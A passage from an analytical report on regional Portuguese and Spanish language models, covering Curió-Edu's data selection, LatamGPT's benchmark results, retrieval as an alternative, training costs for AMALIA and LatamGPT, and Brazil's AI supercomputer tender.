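### Choosing text instead of adding more

After Curió 7B plateaued, Almeida and colleagues tested whether better text would help more than extra text. They trained Curió-Edu 7B from the same Llama 2 model, using only part of their Portuguese web collection. Software had already scored every page for educational value and for science and mathematics content, and they kept the pages that scored above 2.5 on either scale. These pages contained about 10 billion tokens, and the model was trained on them twice. They also evaluated Curió 7B after only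 20 billion tokens of unselected text, to compare the two models after equal amounts of training.

| Further training of Llama 2 7B | Tokens processed | PoETa v2 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.5 |
| Unselected pages | 20 billion | 32.9 |
| Unselected pages | 100 billion | 34.6 |
| Selected pages, twice | 20 billion | 37.6 |

Training on five times as much unselected text added 1.7 points, while selecting the pages added 4.7 points without any increase in training. The size of Curió-Edu's advantage is a little uncertain, because Almeida and colleagues also give its final score as 36.3, which would cut its lead over the 100-billion-token model from 3.0 points to 1.7.

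The selection also appears to have prevented the losses in code and mathematics. Curió-Edu scored 44.2 on code and 14.4 on mathematics, against 41.0 and 10.5 for Curió 7B. Both scores are slightly above those of Llama 2, according to the changes in PoETa v2. Science pages in Portuguese may have worked as a kind of replay, keeping in use the skills that the base model had learned in English.

Curió-Edu's lead over the 100-billion-token model is largest on general knowledge (8.9 points) and exams (7.8 points), and is at most 0.2 points on common sense and text understanding. The selected educational pages therefore seem to have added more knowledge of facts and school subjects than the unselected pages did, but to have improved the model's Portuguese about equally. The benchmark has many exam-style questions, which educational pages resemble more than ordinary web pages do, so the results somewhat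 overstate the method's benefit. Some of the selected pages may even contain old exam questions with their answers. Repeating the comparison on exams newer than the web collection would show how much this affects the results.

More unselected text was not always better, either. As Curió 7B's training went from 20 to 100 billion tokens, its score on Brazilian tasks rose from 33.1 to 36.3, but its general knowledge score fell from 40.8 to 37.6. The fall could be chance, since there was only one training run of each kind, but it is another possible sign of forgetting.

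The advantage of selection did not carry over to the 1.1-billion-parameter model. It scored 13.7 with selected pages, compared with 14.4 after 100 billion unselected tokens and 13.0 after 20 billion. Almeida and colleagues conclude that only larger models can make full use of better text. They tested only two sizes, neither above 7 billion parameters, which is too few to establish that.

### LatamGPT

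The largest experiment of this kind is LatamGPT. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, launched it in Santiago on February 10, 2026, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026), and released the parameters on June 1. A copy of its model card on Hugging Face describes it as an adaptation of Llama 3.1 70B, with continued pretraining on about 297 billion tokens, including data from 20 countries in the region, followed by fine-tuning on instructions and conversations in Spanish, Portuguese and English.

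In the slides *Latam GPT* (2026), Omar Florez, the project's head of pretraining, explains why the team collected text from universities, national libraries and congresses. In a general web collection, a few common words account for most of the tokens, while the names of Latin American people, places and dishes appear very rarely, so a model learns little about them unless someone deliberately adds more text that contains them. The team planned to train first on a general mixture of 240 billion tokens, then on 60 billion tokens of higher-quality text and questions with answers.

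The project also built two tests of knowledge about Latin America:

- *CHOCLO* has questions that software generated from Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia, about well-known Latin American people, places, foods and other subjects.
- *Trueque* comes from people. The team collected questions and answers over six months from Latin American users of a chat site, and cleaned and filtered them. The first public version has 500 questions.

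CENIA released LatamGPT without any scores. The most detailed results so far come from *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, by Vladimir Araujo (2026), an outside researcher. He compared LatamGPT with three other models that can follow instructions: Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 70B and two newer models less than half its size. An LLM judge decided whether each answer to the CHOCLO and Trueque questions matched the reference answer.

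| Test (number of questions) | LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (104,847) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (500) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX, exam questions (11,759) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics (250) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench, emotional reasoning (168) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
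| HeadQA, medical exams (2,742) | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |

(Gemma's HeadQA score is below chance, and Araujo treats it as a fault in the test.)

All the questions were in Spanish. The results therefore don't show whether the Portuguese part of the training made LatamGPT any better in Portuguese.

As of early December 2026, CENIA does not appear to have published the technical report promised in the model card. Florez's slides include a chart of several models' results on the project's own benchmark but don't describe how the team ran the comparison. The latest announcement is about cloud capacity for maintaining and extending the model, and TeleSemana covered it on October 30 in *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

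### How much the regional text added

Most of LatamGPT's lead over Gemma and Qwen on CHOCLO was already present in Llama, without any of the regional text. LatamGPT scores 8.2 points higher than Gemma, and Llama scores 6.3 points higher, about three-quarters of that lead. For Qwen the share is about 85%. Llama has more than twice as many parameters as either newer model, which probably lets it store more obscure facts. Araujo instead reads the CHOCLO result as evidence that the regional text gave LatamGPT facts that Gemma and Qwen never saw in training.

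The remaining 1.9 points amount to about 2,000 more correct answers. This is far more than sampling error would explain, because with so many questions the margin of error for the difference is about 0.4 points. LatamGPT's net gain is still small for a project of this scale, equal to only about 3% of the number of questions that Llama missed.

LatamGPT's lead over Llama was 2.7 points on easy questions, 1.6 on intermediate ones and 1.3 on hard ones, although regional text should help most with rare facts. One reason may be that the questions in the CHOCLO test are about subjects popular enough to have Wikidata entries, and Llama's training data probably already covered many of these through Wikipedia. The test may miss much of what LatamGPT learned from library collections and congressional records that no web crawler had copied.

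Llama 3.1 may also have had less to gain from extra text than Llama 1. If 8% of its roughly 15 trillion training tokens were multilingual, about 1.2 trillion were in languages other than English. Nobody outside Meta knows how many of those were in Spanish or came from Latin America. Still, the contrast with Sabiá 7B is consistent with the idea that extra text helps most when the base model was trained on little text of that kind.

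On Trueque, LatamGPT's 2.6-point lead over Llama is 13 questions out of 500. If the two scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. In a paired comparison like the one for PT-Completions, a 13-question lead would pass the usual 5% threshold only if exactly one of the models was right on about 40 questions or fewer, under 10% of the test. Araujo published only the totals, so this comparison can't be done, and the Trueque scores are not firm evidence that LatamGPT knows more than Llama.

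Gemma's 12.8-point lead over LatamGPT on Trueque is well outside the margin of error. This casts doubt on Araujo's conclusion that LatamGPT best captures Latin American knowledge, because Trueque's questions come from users in the region, while software wrote CHOCLO's. A person choosing a chatbot for everyday questions about the region would have more reason to trust Trueque, although its first version has only 500 questions.

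The absolute scores are less reliable than the differences between them. Araujo used a single judge and scored answers only as right or wrong, whereas CHOCLO's own method also uses other measures to compare the wording and meaning of answers. He ran almost every test only once and switched off extended reasoning in Gemma and Qwen.

### The drop in general ability

LatamGPT scored 15.7 points lower than Llama on MMLU-ProX. That is about 1,840 more wrong answers, which can't be chance. It also scored 10 points lower on school mathematics. Araujo's second post, *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026), states that continued pretraining caused the lower scores and describes the Llama column as the base model from which LatamGPT started. The first post is more careful, identifying the column as Meta's chat version and treating forgetting as a hypothesis.

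LatamGPT and the Llama model it is compared with differ in more than the regional text. Both start from the same Llama base. CENIA made LatamGPT by continuing to pretrain that base and then fine-tuning it, while Meta fine-tuned the comparison model. A gap between the two could come from either the continued pretraining or the fine-tuning.

Araujo argues that LatamGPT's loss came in the first stage, before fine-tuning. Meta's fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 70B from 79.3 to 83.6 on the English MMLU, so Araujo reasons that fine-tuning should have raised LatamGPT's score as well. This assumes that CENIA's fine-tuning was as good as Meta's. A smaller or less varied set of fine-tuning examples could leave a model worse at exams than a well-tuned one.

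The project's own figures make forgetting more likely. Florez's slides show accuracy on MMLU falling from 73% to 63% under the heading of catastrophic forgetting. They then compare learning rates from 0.0001 down to 0.000001, with replayed science and mathematics text at the two lower rates. The team seems to have seen a serious loss in at least one run and looked for a way to limit it. Forgetting clearly occurred during the project, but the slides don't identify the run or give a score for the released model, so how much of it remains in that version is unknown.

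A third possible cause is the test software. MMLU-ProX and MGSM count an answer only if it matches the expected one exactly, so a correct answer in an unexpected form gets no credit. According to the model card, changing LatamGPT's built-in conversation format can make its answers worse or end them incorrectly. Its project page also lists a bug report about the model repeating one of its formatting markers endlessly when used through an online service. LatamGPT did as well as Llama on HeadQA, which uses a different scoring method and may depend less on how the model writes its answer. None of this shows that the 15.7-point gap is an artifact, but checking a few hundred failed answers would show how many were wrong and how many were only badly formatted.

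To separate the two training stages, someone would have to run the same tests on four versions:

- the original Llama 3.1 70B base model;
- that model after continued pretraining only;
- that model after CENIA's fine-tuning only;
- the released LatamGPT, which went through both.

A large drop in score would be due to continued pretraining if it appeared in the second version, and to fine-tuning if it appeared only in the third. In late July 2026, the project's page offered only the released model and a small tool that estimates how predictable a text is, so outsiders could not run this comparison. Fine-tuning could also have raised or lowered LatamGPT's gain on CHOCLO.

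### Looking up local facts when someone asks

Araujo's alternative is to leave the model alone and give it the regional data when a question needs it. This is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation. A typical system works as follows:

1. Software divides a collection of documents into short passages.
2. When a user asks a question, the software uses a sentence encoder to find the passages closest to it in meaning.
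3. The model receives the question together with these passages and writes an answer, ideally with a link to the source.

Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model can't lose what it learned in training. Adding a new law or election result takes only a new document, and the same collection works with any model, including newer ones. LatamGPT, by contrast, inherited the limits of a base model from 2024, and Gemma 4 beat it by 37 points on MMLU-ProX with less than half as many parameters.

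Araujo did not measure how well retrieval would work, but his scores show how little it would need to achieve. Let k be the share of questions that a model answers correctly alone, f the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and s the share of its right answers that misleading passages spoil. Then

score with retrieval = k + (1 − k) × f − k × s

Llama has a k of 0.376 on CHOCLO. If retrieval made 5% of its right answers wrong, it would have to correct only about 6% of the wrong ones for Llama to match LatamGPT's 39.5. For Gemma 4, which starts from 31.3, retrieval would have to correct about 14%, and the model would keep its much higher scores in mathematics and on exams. These thresholds look low for a system with a good document collection. CHOCLO would be too easy a test, though, because its answers come from Wikidata, which the system could search. Trueque would be a fairer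 one. The most useful experiment would run Llama and LatamGPT on Trueque, each with and without retrieval, which would also show whether the gains from regional training and retrieval add to each other.

Regional pilots have so far produced practical lessons rather than scores. *IA Trazable para datos públicos* (Del Boca and Vázquez, 2026) describes a pilot by the Open Knowledge Foundation, an open-data nonprofit, that connects a language model to government data, with Uruguay as the demonstration. The model interprets the question and picks one of several prepared tools, the tool fetches the data, and the model explains the result, with tables or charts where they help. Del Boca and Vázquez chose prepared tools partly because they found that language models were poor at writing database queries.

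They report that the quality of the answers depends heavily on the data and its descriptions, and that testing takes time and people who know the subject. They also warn that some models will produce an answer from unsuitable data instead of indicating that they can't answer. Experts who tried the system could see that missing answers came from missing data, which encouraged them to add more. A similar gap in LatamGPT would be much harder to trace, and filling it could require another round of training.

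Retrieval depends on the search finding the right passage, which is not guaranteed in Portuguese. In the tests by Okamura and colleagues, the encoder made specially for Portuguese was worse at retrieving documents than most multilingual ones. Retrieval also depends on someone having written the fact down and made the document available. According to the model card, LatamGPT's training text will be released on Hugging Face. That collection could be more useful for retrieval than the model itself, if the contributing institutions allow this use.

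Retrieval helps a model that lacks facts much more than one that lacks the language. A model as weak in Portuguese as Llama 1 would have trouble understanding the Portuguese passages it received, while 10 billion tokens of further training fixed most of that weakness. Retrieved documents also won't reliably make a model write European rather than Brazilian Portuguese. The strongest models of late 2026 have little language gap left in Portuguese, so for them the choice between retrieval and continued pretraining depends mostly on local knowledge, where continued pretraining has so far produced only a small measured gain.

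## The data, computing and money behind regional models

Whether continued pretraining is worthwhile depends partly on what it costs in text, computing time and salaries.

### How much text there is

Most pretraining text starts as a web crawl, a bulk copy of public web pages. In recent crawls by Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose free copies many developers use, a little over 40% of the pages are in English, 4% to 5% in Spanish and about 2% in Portuguese. Portuguese speakers make up about 3% of the world's population, so the web somewhat underrepresents the language.

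Developers' own choices can reduce that share much further. Meta reported that Llama 2's training text was 89.7% English, 0.13% Spanish and 0.09% Portuguese, which is about 1.8 billion Portuguese tokens out of 2 trillion. This Portuguese share is roughly twenty times smaller than the one in the crawls, so a lack of Portuguese web pages can't explain it. By contrast, the training text of BLOOM, a multilingual model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, was about 11% Spanish and 5% Portuguese. Most large developers no longer publish such breakdowns.

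Almeida and colleagues list the text behind the main Portuguese models in PoETa v2. The table adds AMALIA.

| Model | Starting point | Portuguese text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| TeenyTinyLlama, up to 0.46B | none | 6.2 billion |
| Cabrita 3B | OpenLLaMA 3B | 7 billion |
| Sabiá 7B | Llama 1 7B | 7.8 or 10 billion |
| GlórIA, up to 2.7B (European Portuguese) | none | 35.5 billion |
| Curió 7B | Llama 2 7B | 100 billion |
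| Tucano, up to 2.4B | none | up to 500 billion |
| AMALIA 9B (European Portuguese) | EuroLLM-9B | 5.8 billion, plus some in a multilingual mixture |

These figures count the tokens the models processed, and the collections themselves can be smaller. GigaVerbo, the collection behind Tucano, has about 200 billion tokens, so a training run of 500 billion tokens must have passed over it more than once. ClassiCC-PT, which the Curió models used, has about 120 billion. The Portuguese part of FineWeb2, a multilingual collection that Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl, has roughly 100 billion words. Hugging Face's English collection, FineWeb, has about 15 trillion tokens, on the order of a hundred times as much as each Portuguese collection. The Portuguese collections draw on many of the same web pages, so adding their sizes together would overstate how much text exists.

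### From 195 terabytes to 5.8 billion tokens

AMALIA's developers needed text from Portugal in particular, and they took it from Arquivo.pt, the country's web archive. Simplício and colleagues copied 195 terabytes directly from the archive's data center and filtered it in several steps:

1. They dropped every address ending in .br, to reduce the amount of Brazilian Portuguese, along with sites on a blacklist of adult and similar content.
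2. Software extracted the readable text from each page's code and deleted very short or repeated lines.
3. Automatic filters removed text in other languages, repetitive text and text with other signs of poor quality.
4. The developers removed email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses of computers, and repaired garbled characters.
5. A program compared short fingerprints of the documents to find near-copies and kept one of each.
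6. A classifier sorted the remaining text into high, medium and low quality, and the developers kept the first two groups.

At about four bytes per token, the remaining 5.8 billion tokens take up some 23 gigabytes, or one part in 8,000 of the original. That ratio exaggerates how much writing the filters rejected, because web archives also store images and page code, and they save the same pages again year after year. Simplício and colleagues don't report how much each step removed.

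The .br rule also misclassifies some text. It keeps a Brazilian blog hosted on a .com address and discards anything a Portuguese author published on a .br site. Looser filters or other sources can yield much more text. *Fine PT-PT Web*, for example, has 41 billion tokens of European Portuguese, seven times as much.

### Estimating the cost of training

Developers rarely publish what they spent on training, but the number of arithmetic operations can be estimated from a model's shape. Almeida and colleagues use

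M = 72 × layers × width² + 12 × layers × width

C = M × training tokens

A model processes text through a stack of layers, and its width is how many numbers represent each token in a layer. M is the number of operations needed to train on one token. The 72 is 12 × 6, because a typical layer has about 12 × width² parameters and training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

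Llama 1 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so the first term is 72 × 32 × 4,096² = 38.65 billion. The second term adds less than 0.002 billion. Llama 1 was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which gives a C of 38.6 in the units that Almeida and colleagues use, or 38.6 billion trillion operations. The 10 billion Portuguese tokens added for Sabiá 7B raise this to 39.0, an increase of 1%. (Almeida and colleagues also give 7.8 billion tokens for Sabiá, which rounds to the same result.) Curió 7B's 100 billion tokens added 5% to the computation used to train Llama 2 7B.

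The second term is so small because Almeida and colleagues left out the length of the text that the model processes at once, since some models train on different lengths at different stages. With passages of 2,048 tokens, the full term would add about 8% to the computation needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model. At 32,768 tokens, it would be larger than the first term. The formula therefore works well for comparing older models but understates the computation needed to train on long passages.

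### How well cost predicts Portuguese scores

Almeida and colleagues compared models' costs with their scores in nine categories of PoETa v2 tasks. R², the share of the differences between models' scores that cost accounts for, ranged from 0.70 for social media posts to 0.84 for exams and text understanding. Repeating the calculation on the overall scores of the 24 open models, with cost on a logarithmic scale, also gives about 0.84. Scores rise by about 7 points with each doubling of cost.

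The relationship is strong, but a model's score typically differs by about 8 points from what its cost predicts. Some models with similar costs have scores that are much further apart.

| Model | Cost | PoETa v2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 1B | 76 | 18.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 86 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 1 7B | 94 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 580 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 466 | 63.7 |
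| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,631 | 71.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 2,717 | 70.5 |

Almeida and colleagues suggest that Qwen models do better than Llama models because they were trained on more Portuguese. The Falcon figure probably reflects how its training tokens were counted. The developers made the smallest Falcon 3 models by cutting down a larger one and training the result briefly, so counting 14 trillion tokens for Falcon 3 1B greatly overstates the computing used to train it.

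For anyone planning a regional model, Sabiá 7B is the most useful exception to the general trend, under which 1% more computing should raise a score by about 0.1 points. Sabiá 7B gained 12.5 points because its base model had been trained on so little Portuguese.

### What AMALIA cost

Simplício and colleagues report the computing time for each stage of AMALIA's training, which ran entirely on Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs).

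| Stage | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 256 | 80 | 20,480 |
| Fine-tuning | 64 | 76 | 4,864 |
| Learning to prefer better answers | 64 | 12 | 768 |
| Total | | | 26,112 |

At an assumed rental price of €2 to €4 per GPU-hour, the reported training time would cost €52,000 to €104,000. The project received €5.5 million from Portugal's share of the European Union's recovery fund, according to *Governo lança Amália, modelo linguagem aberto de IA para "soberania digital"* (Amado, 2026). The training time would account for 1% to 2% of that budget.

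Staff probably account for most of the rest of the budget. Amado reports that 60 researchers worked on AMALIA over 18 months. If all had worked full time, that would be 90 years of work, and paying about €61,000 for each year would use up the whole budget. Many were surely part-time, and the money also had to cover processing data and building tests. The total of 26,112 GPU-hours also leaves out failed and experimental runs. For example, Simplício and colleagues tried several ways of generating answers for the last stage. Generating training text with a 27-billion-parameter model takes GPUs too.

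AMALIA cost little mainly because others had already paid for its base model, EuroLLM-9B. A European team pretrained that model on about 4 trillion tokens, using 400 H100 chips of MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona in which Portugal is a partner. AMALIA's own pretraining used about 107 billion tokens, less than 3% of that number. Of these, 5.8 billion, or 5%, came from Arquivo.pt. The rest was EuroLLM's existing mixture of European languages, extra code and long documents.

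The fine-tuning data has about 3.2 billion tokens, very little of it written by people for the project. About 17% of the tokens are in datasets entirely in Portuguese, and most of those came from language models or machine translation. A linguist prepared 200 examples on subjects such as phonetics, spelling and idioms, totaling fewer than 19,000 tokens. Hiring more linguists would raise the cost of a project like this much faster than renting more GPUs, but AMALIA scored low on word games and sounds, so the expense may be worthwhile.

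A second phase will run until 2027 with another €1.5 million, intended for developing the model further and for computing infrastructure under national control.

### LatamGPT, Tucano and Lumi

LatamGPT took much more computing than AMALIA. Its base model, Llama 3.1 70B, has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so each training token takes ten times as much computing as it does for a 7-billion-parameter model. Continued pretraining on 297 billion tokens comes to a C of about 115, which is three times the computing needed to pretrain Llama 1 7B from scratch and 2% of what Meta used to pretrain the base model on 15 trillion tokens.

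At a third of their peak speed, which is typical of a well-tuned run, H100 chips would need about 97,000 GPU-hours for this. Microsoft has promised the project $250,000 in cloud credits, which would buy roughly 25,000 to 62,000 GPU-hours at $4 to $10 an hour. The credits could pay for a good deal of fine-tuning and for running the model, but probably not for repeating its pretraining on a newer base.

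The first generation of Brazil's Tucano models was trained from scratch. The largest has 2.4 billion parameters and was trained on at most 500 billion tokens, for a C of about 7, compared with 580 for Llama 3.1 8B. Almeida and colleagues think this undertraining may explain Tucano's trouble with prompts that contain worked examples. More computing wouldn't have been enough to fix this, because the developers would have had to repeat GigaVerbo about 75 times to match Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens, and a model learns less from each repetition. A developer who wants a large model that handles Portuguese well therefore has to add other languages or start from someone else's model, as the Tucano developers did for their second generation.

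Lumi, from the Federal University of Goiás in central Brazil, is a small model with 4 billion parameters that companies can train further on their own data, according to Del Carmen (2026), in *Universidade brasileira lança IA para reduzir dependência estrangeira*. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 8 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card, whereas LatamGPT takes up about 140. Smaller models do have less general ability than larger ones. Among the Qwen 3 models in PoETa v2, the 4-billion version scored 59.2 and the 14-billion version 70.5. That difference may not matter much for sorting invoices or answering questions from a company's own manuals.

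### Brazil's supercomputer

Brazil has the most ambitious public plan in the region. Its national AI plan (PBIA) provides for R$23 billion from 2024 to 2028, and the government expects the plan's central supercomputer to rank among the world's ten most powerful for AI, according to Strickland and Borges (2026) in *Infraestrutura ainda é desafio para soberania digital*. In August 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced that the machine would go to a science park in Macaíba, near Natal in the northeast. Vilela (2026), in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, puts its cost at just over R$1 billion. The supercomputer was part of a R$2.5 billion package that also includes more than R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chip development, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026).

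The National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) handles the technical side, and a support foundation, FACC, is running the purchase of the computer. FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026) lists developing and running models in Portuguese for Brazilian needs among its purposes. The computer can draw at most 3 megawatts. A current AI chip needs roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, counting cooling fans, processors and network equipment, so the limit allows perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 chips. The largest private AI data centers draw hundreds of megawatts, so a place among the world's top ten looks out of reach if the ranking includes private companies, and doubtful even if it excludes them.

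The machine would be large for regional models, however. If it had 1,500 chips no faster than an H100, it could repeat all of AMALIA's reported training in about 17 hours and LatamGPT's continued pretraining in under three days. Pretraining a model like Llama 3.1 70B from scratch would take about four and a half months if no one else used the machine, and newer chips would shorten that considerably. The supply of good Portuguese text would then limit a Portuguese model far more than computing would.

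Bidders must report results on MLPerf, an industry standard set of speed tests, and the energy their machines use to train and run Llama models. FACC sets no minimum results. It scores each bidder's result as a fraction of the best one, so the best bidder gets full marks even if every machine is slow. Bidders must also show how performance changes between half and all of the chips. Those without access to a full-size system may test at 5% and 10% of full size instead, but these results are a poor guide to the whole machine's performance because the network between chips usually becomes a bottleneck only at larger scale. The winner must repeat some of the tests on the finished machine.

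### The tender after the election

Bids for the supercomputer were due on October 8, 2026, but FACC moved the date to November 4, after the presidential runoff (Queiroz, 2026, *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*). On October 29, it canceled the November session to revise the technical specifications. In *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, Queiroz (2026) expects the choice of supplier to be delayed until 2027. FACC does not appear to have set a new date by early December.

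Lula was declared the winner of the October 25 runoff, although his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, refused to concede and asked for the results to be annulled, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). The government that started the purchase is therefore likely to finish it.

Queiroz compared the tender documents and found several points that still need to be settled:

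- The original rules gave 70% of the score to technical quality and 30% to price. A correction cut price to 10% and gave 20% to production in Brazil. Assembling a machine in Brazil doesn't give the country control over its chips, which will probably still be foreign designs.
- One document requires a performance guarantee of 10% of the contract and another 5%, a difference of about R$48 million.
- Suppliers may take up to 520 days to deliver, but the scoring rules treat 360 days as the target.
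- The supplier must provide some computing capacity before the machine is installed, possibly through the cloud, and no rule clearly requires that capacity to be in Brazil.

Once FACC republishes the rules, bidders will have 35 working days to submit offers. If FACC republished them in early January 2027 and signed a contract at the start of April, a supplier that took the full 520 days would deliver in September 2028, shortly before the national plan ends. The purchase is estimated at R$959 million, about 4% of the plan's budget, and the agreement funding it runs until August 2030.

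### Does Portuguese cost more tokens?

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so a language that needs more tokens for the same message costs more to use. Developers build a model's vocabulary from a large sample of text. Frequent strings get their own tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces. When the sample is mostly English, common English words stay whole more often than common Portuguese words.

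Major languages written in the Latin alphabet now need only slightly more tokens than English. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it published the token counts for one short greeting in twenty languages. The greeting took 24 tokens in English, 26 in Spanish and 27 in Portuguese, so Portuguese needed about 12% more tokens than English. With the previous vocabulary, the counts had been 27, 29 and 30. One sentence is a tiny sample, though, and each company's vocabulary is different. Anyone choosing a model for heavy use in Portuguese can get a better figure by counting the tokens in a few hundred of their own documents and in English translations of them.

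A vocabulary made for Portuguese should reduce the extra cost, which is one reason to replace a model's original vocabulary, as was done for Tucano 2. The saving matters less for models that may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering a fifty-token question, because the price of an answer then depends mostly on how long they reason and in which language.

### Regional models, or data and tests for everyone

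Governments mostly justify regional models on grounds of independence. FACC argues that relying on foreign computing raises costs, limits available capacity and leaves Brazil dependent in a strategic area. Amado reports that Portugal's prime minister, Luís Montenegro, stressed autonomy and the protection of sensitive data held by the state at AMALIA's launch.

Protecting sensitive data is a weaker reason to train a regional model than it seems, because a hospital can keep its records private by running a downloaded foreign model such as Gemma or Qwen on its own computers. This requires local hardware and staff, but not a locally trained model. The case for a regional model is stronger where foreign models of the same size perform worse. For instance, small open models often struggle to write European Portuguese, which AMALIA writes by default. Sixty researchers in Portugal also now have experience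 of training a large model. That experience will remain useful after AMALIA is out of date, though its value is harder to measure.

The opposing view is that public money would do more good if spent on text collections and tests that any developer can use. One argument is that a model becomes outdated along with its base model, while a well-made collection can be used to train later models. Data can also be cheap. The photographs in GeoDE cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, which is within the range estimated for AMALIA's GPU time.

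Romes Heriberto de Araújo, a software engineering professor in Brazil's federal district, takes a position between the two. Strickland and Borges quote him calling total self-sufficiency an illusion. He thinks Brazil can aim for models adapted to Portuguese, data under national control, the ability to audit and regulate AI, and skilled people. He sees Brazil's best chance in fields where it is already strong, above all agriculture, because imported systems don't deal with tropical pests. He also points out that the country's health, statistical and climate records are scattered across incompatible systems. Organizing them would help a Brazilian model, a foreign one or a retrieval system equally.

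Releasing a Brazilian collection openly doesn't oblige Google or Anthropic to train on it, and if they do, the profits go abroad. Libraries and publishers may share their texts with a regional project but not with everyone. Public tests lose their value once models train on them, as apparently happened with BLEnD, so some questions would have to stay private, and a trusted institution would have to run the models on them.

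The disagreement depends largely on whether the big developers would use good regional data if they had it. If so, a shared collection would improve models that millions of Brazilians already use, without Brazil paying for more computing. Otherwise, the collection would have little effect unless someone trained a regional model on it. An inexpensive way to find out would be to publish a collection about one subject that current models know poorly, then test each developer's next models on private questions about that subject and similar questions about a subject left out of the collection.

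The two approaches also overlap in practice. Simplício and colleagues released four new tests along with AMALIA, and other developers can use them without using the model. GPU time was a small part of the likely cost, so leaving out the training run would have saved little money. For a 70-billion-parameter model, though, repeating the pretraining could cost several hundred thousand dollars for each new base model.
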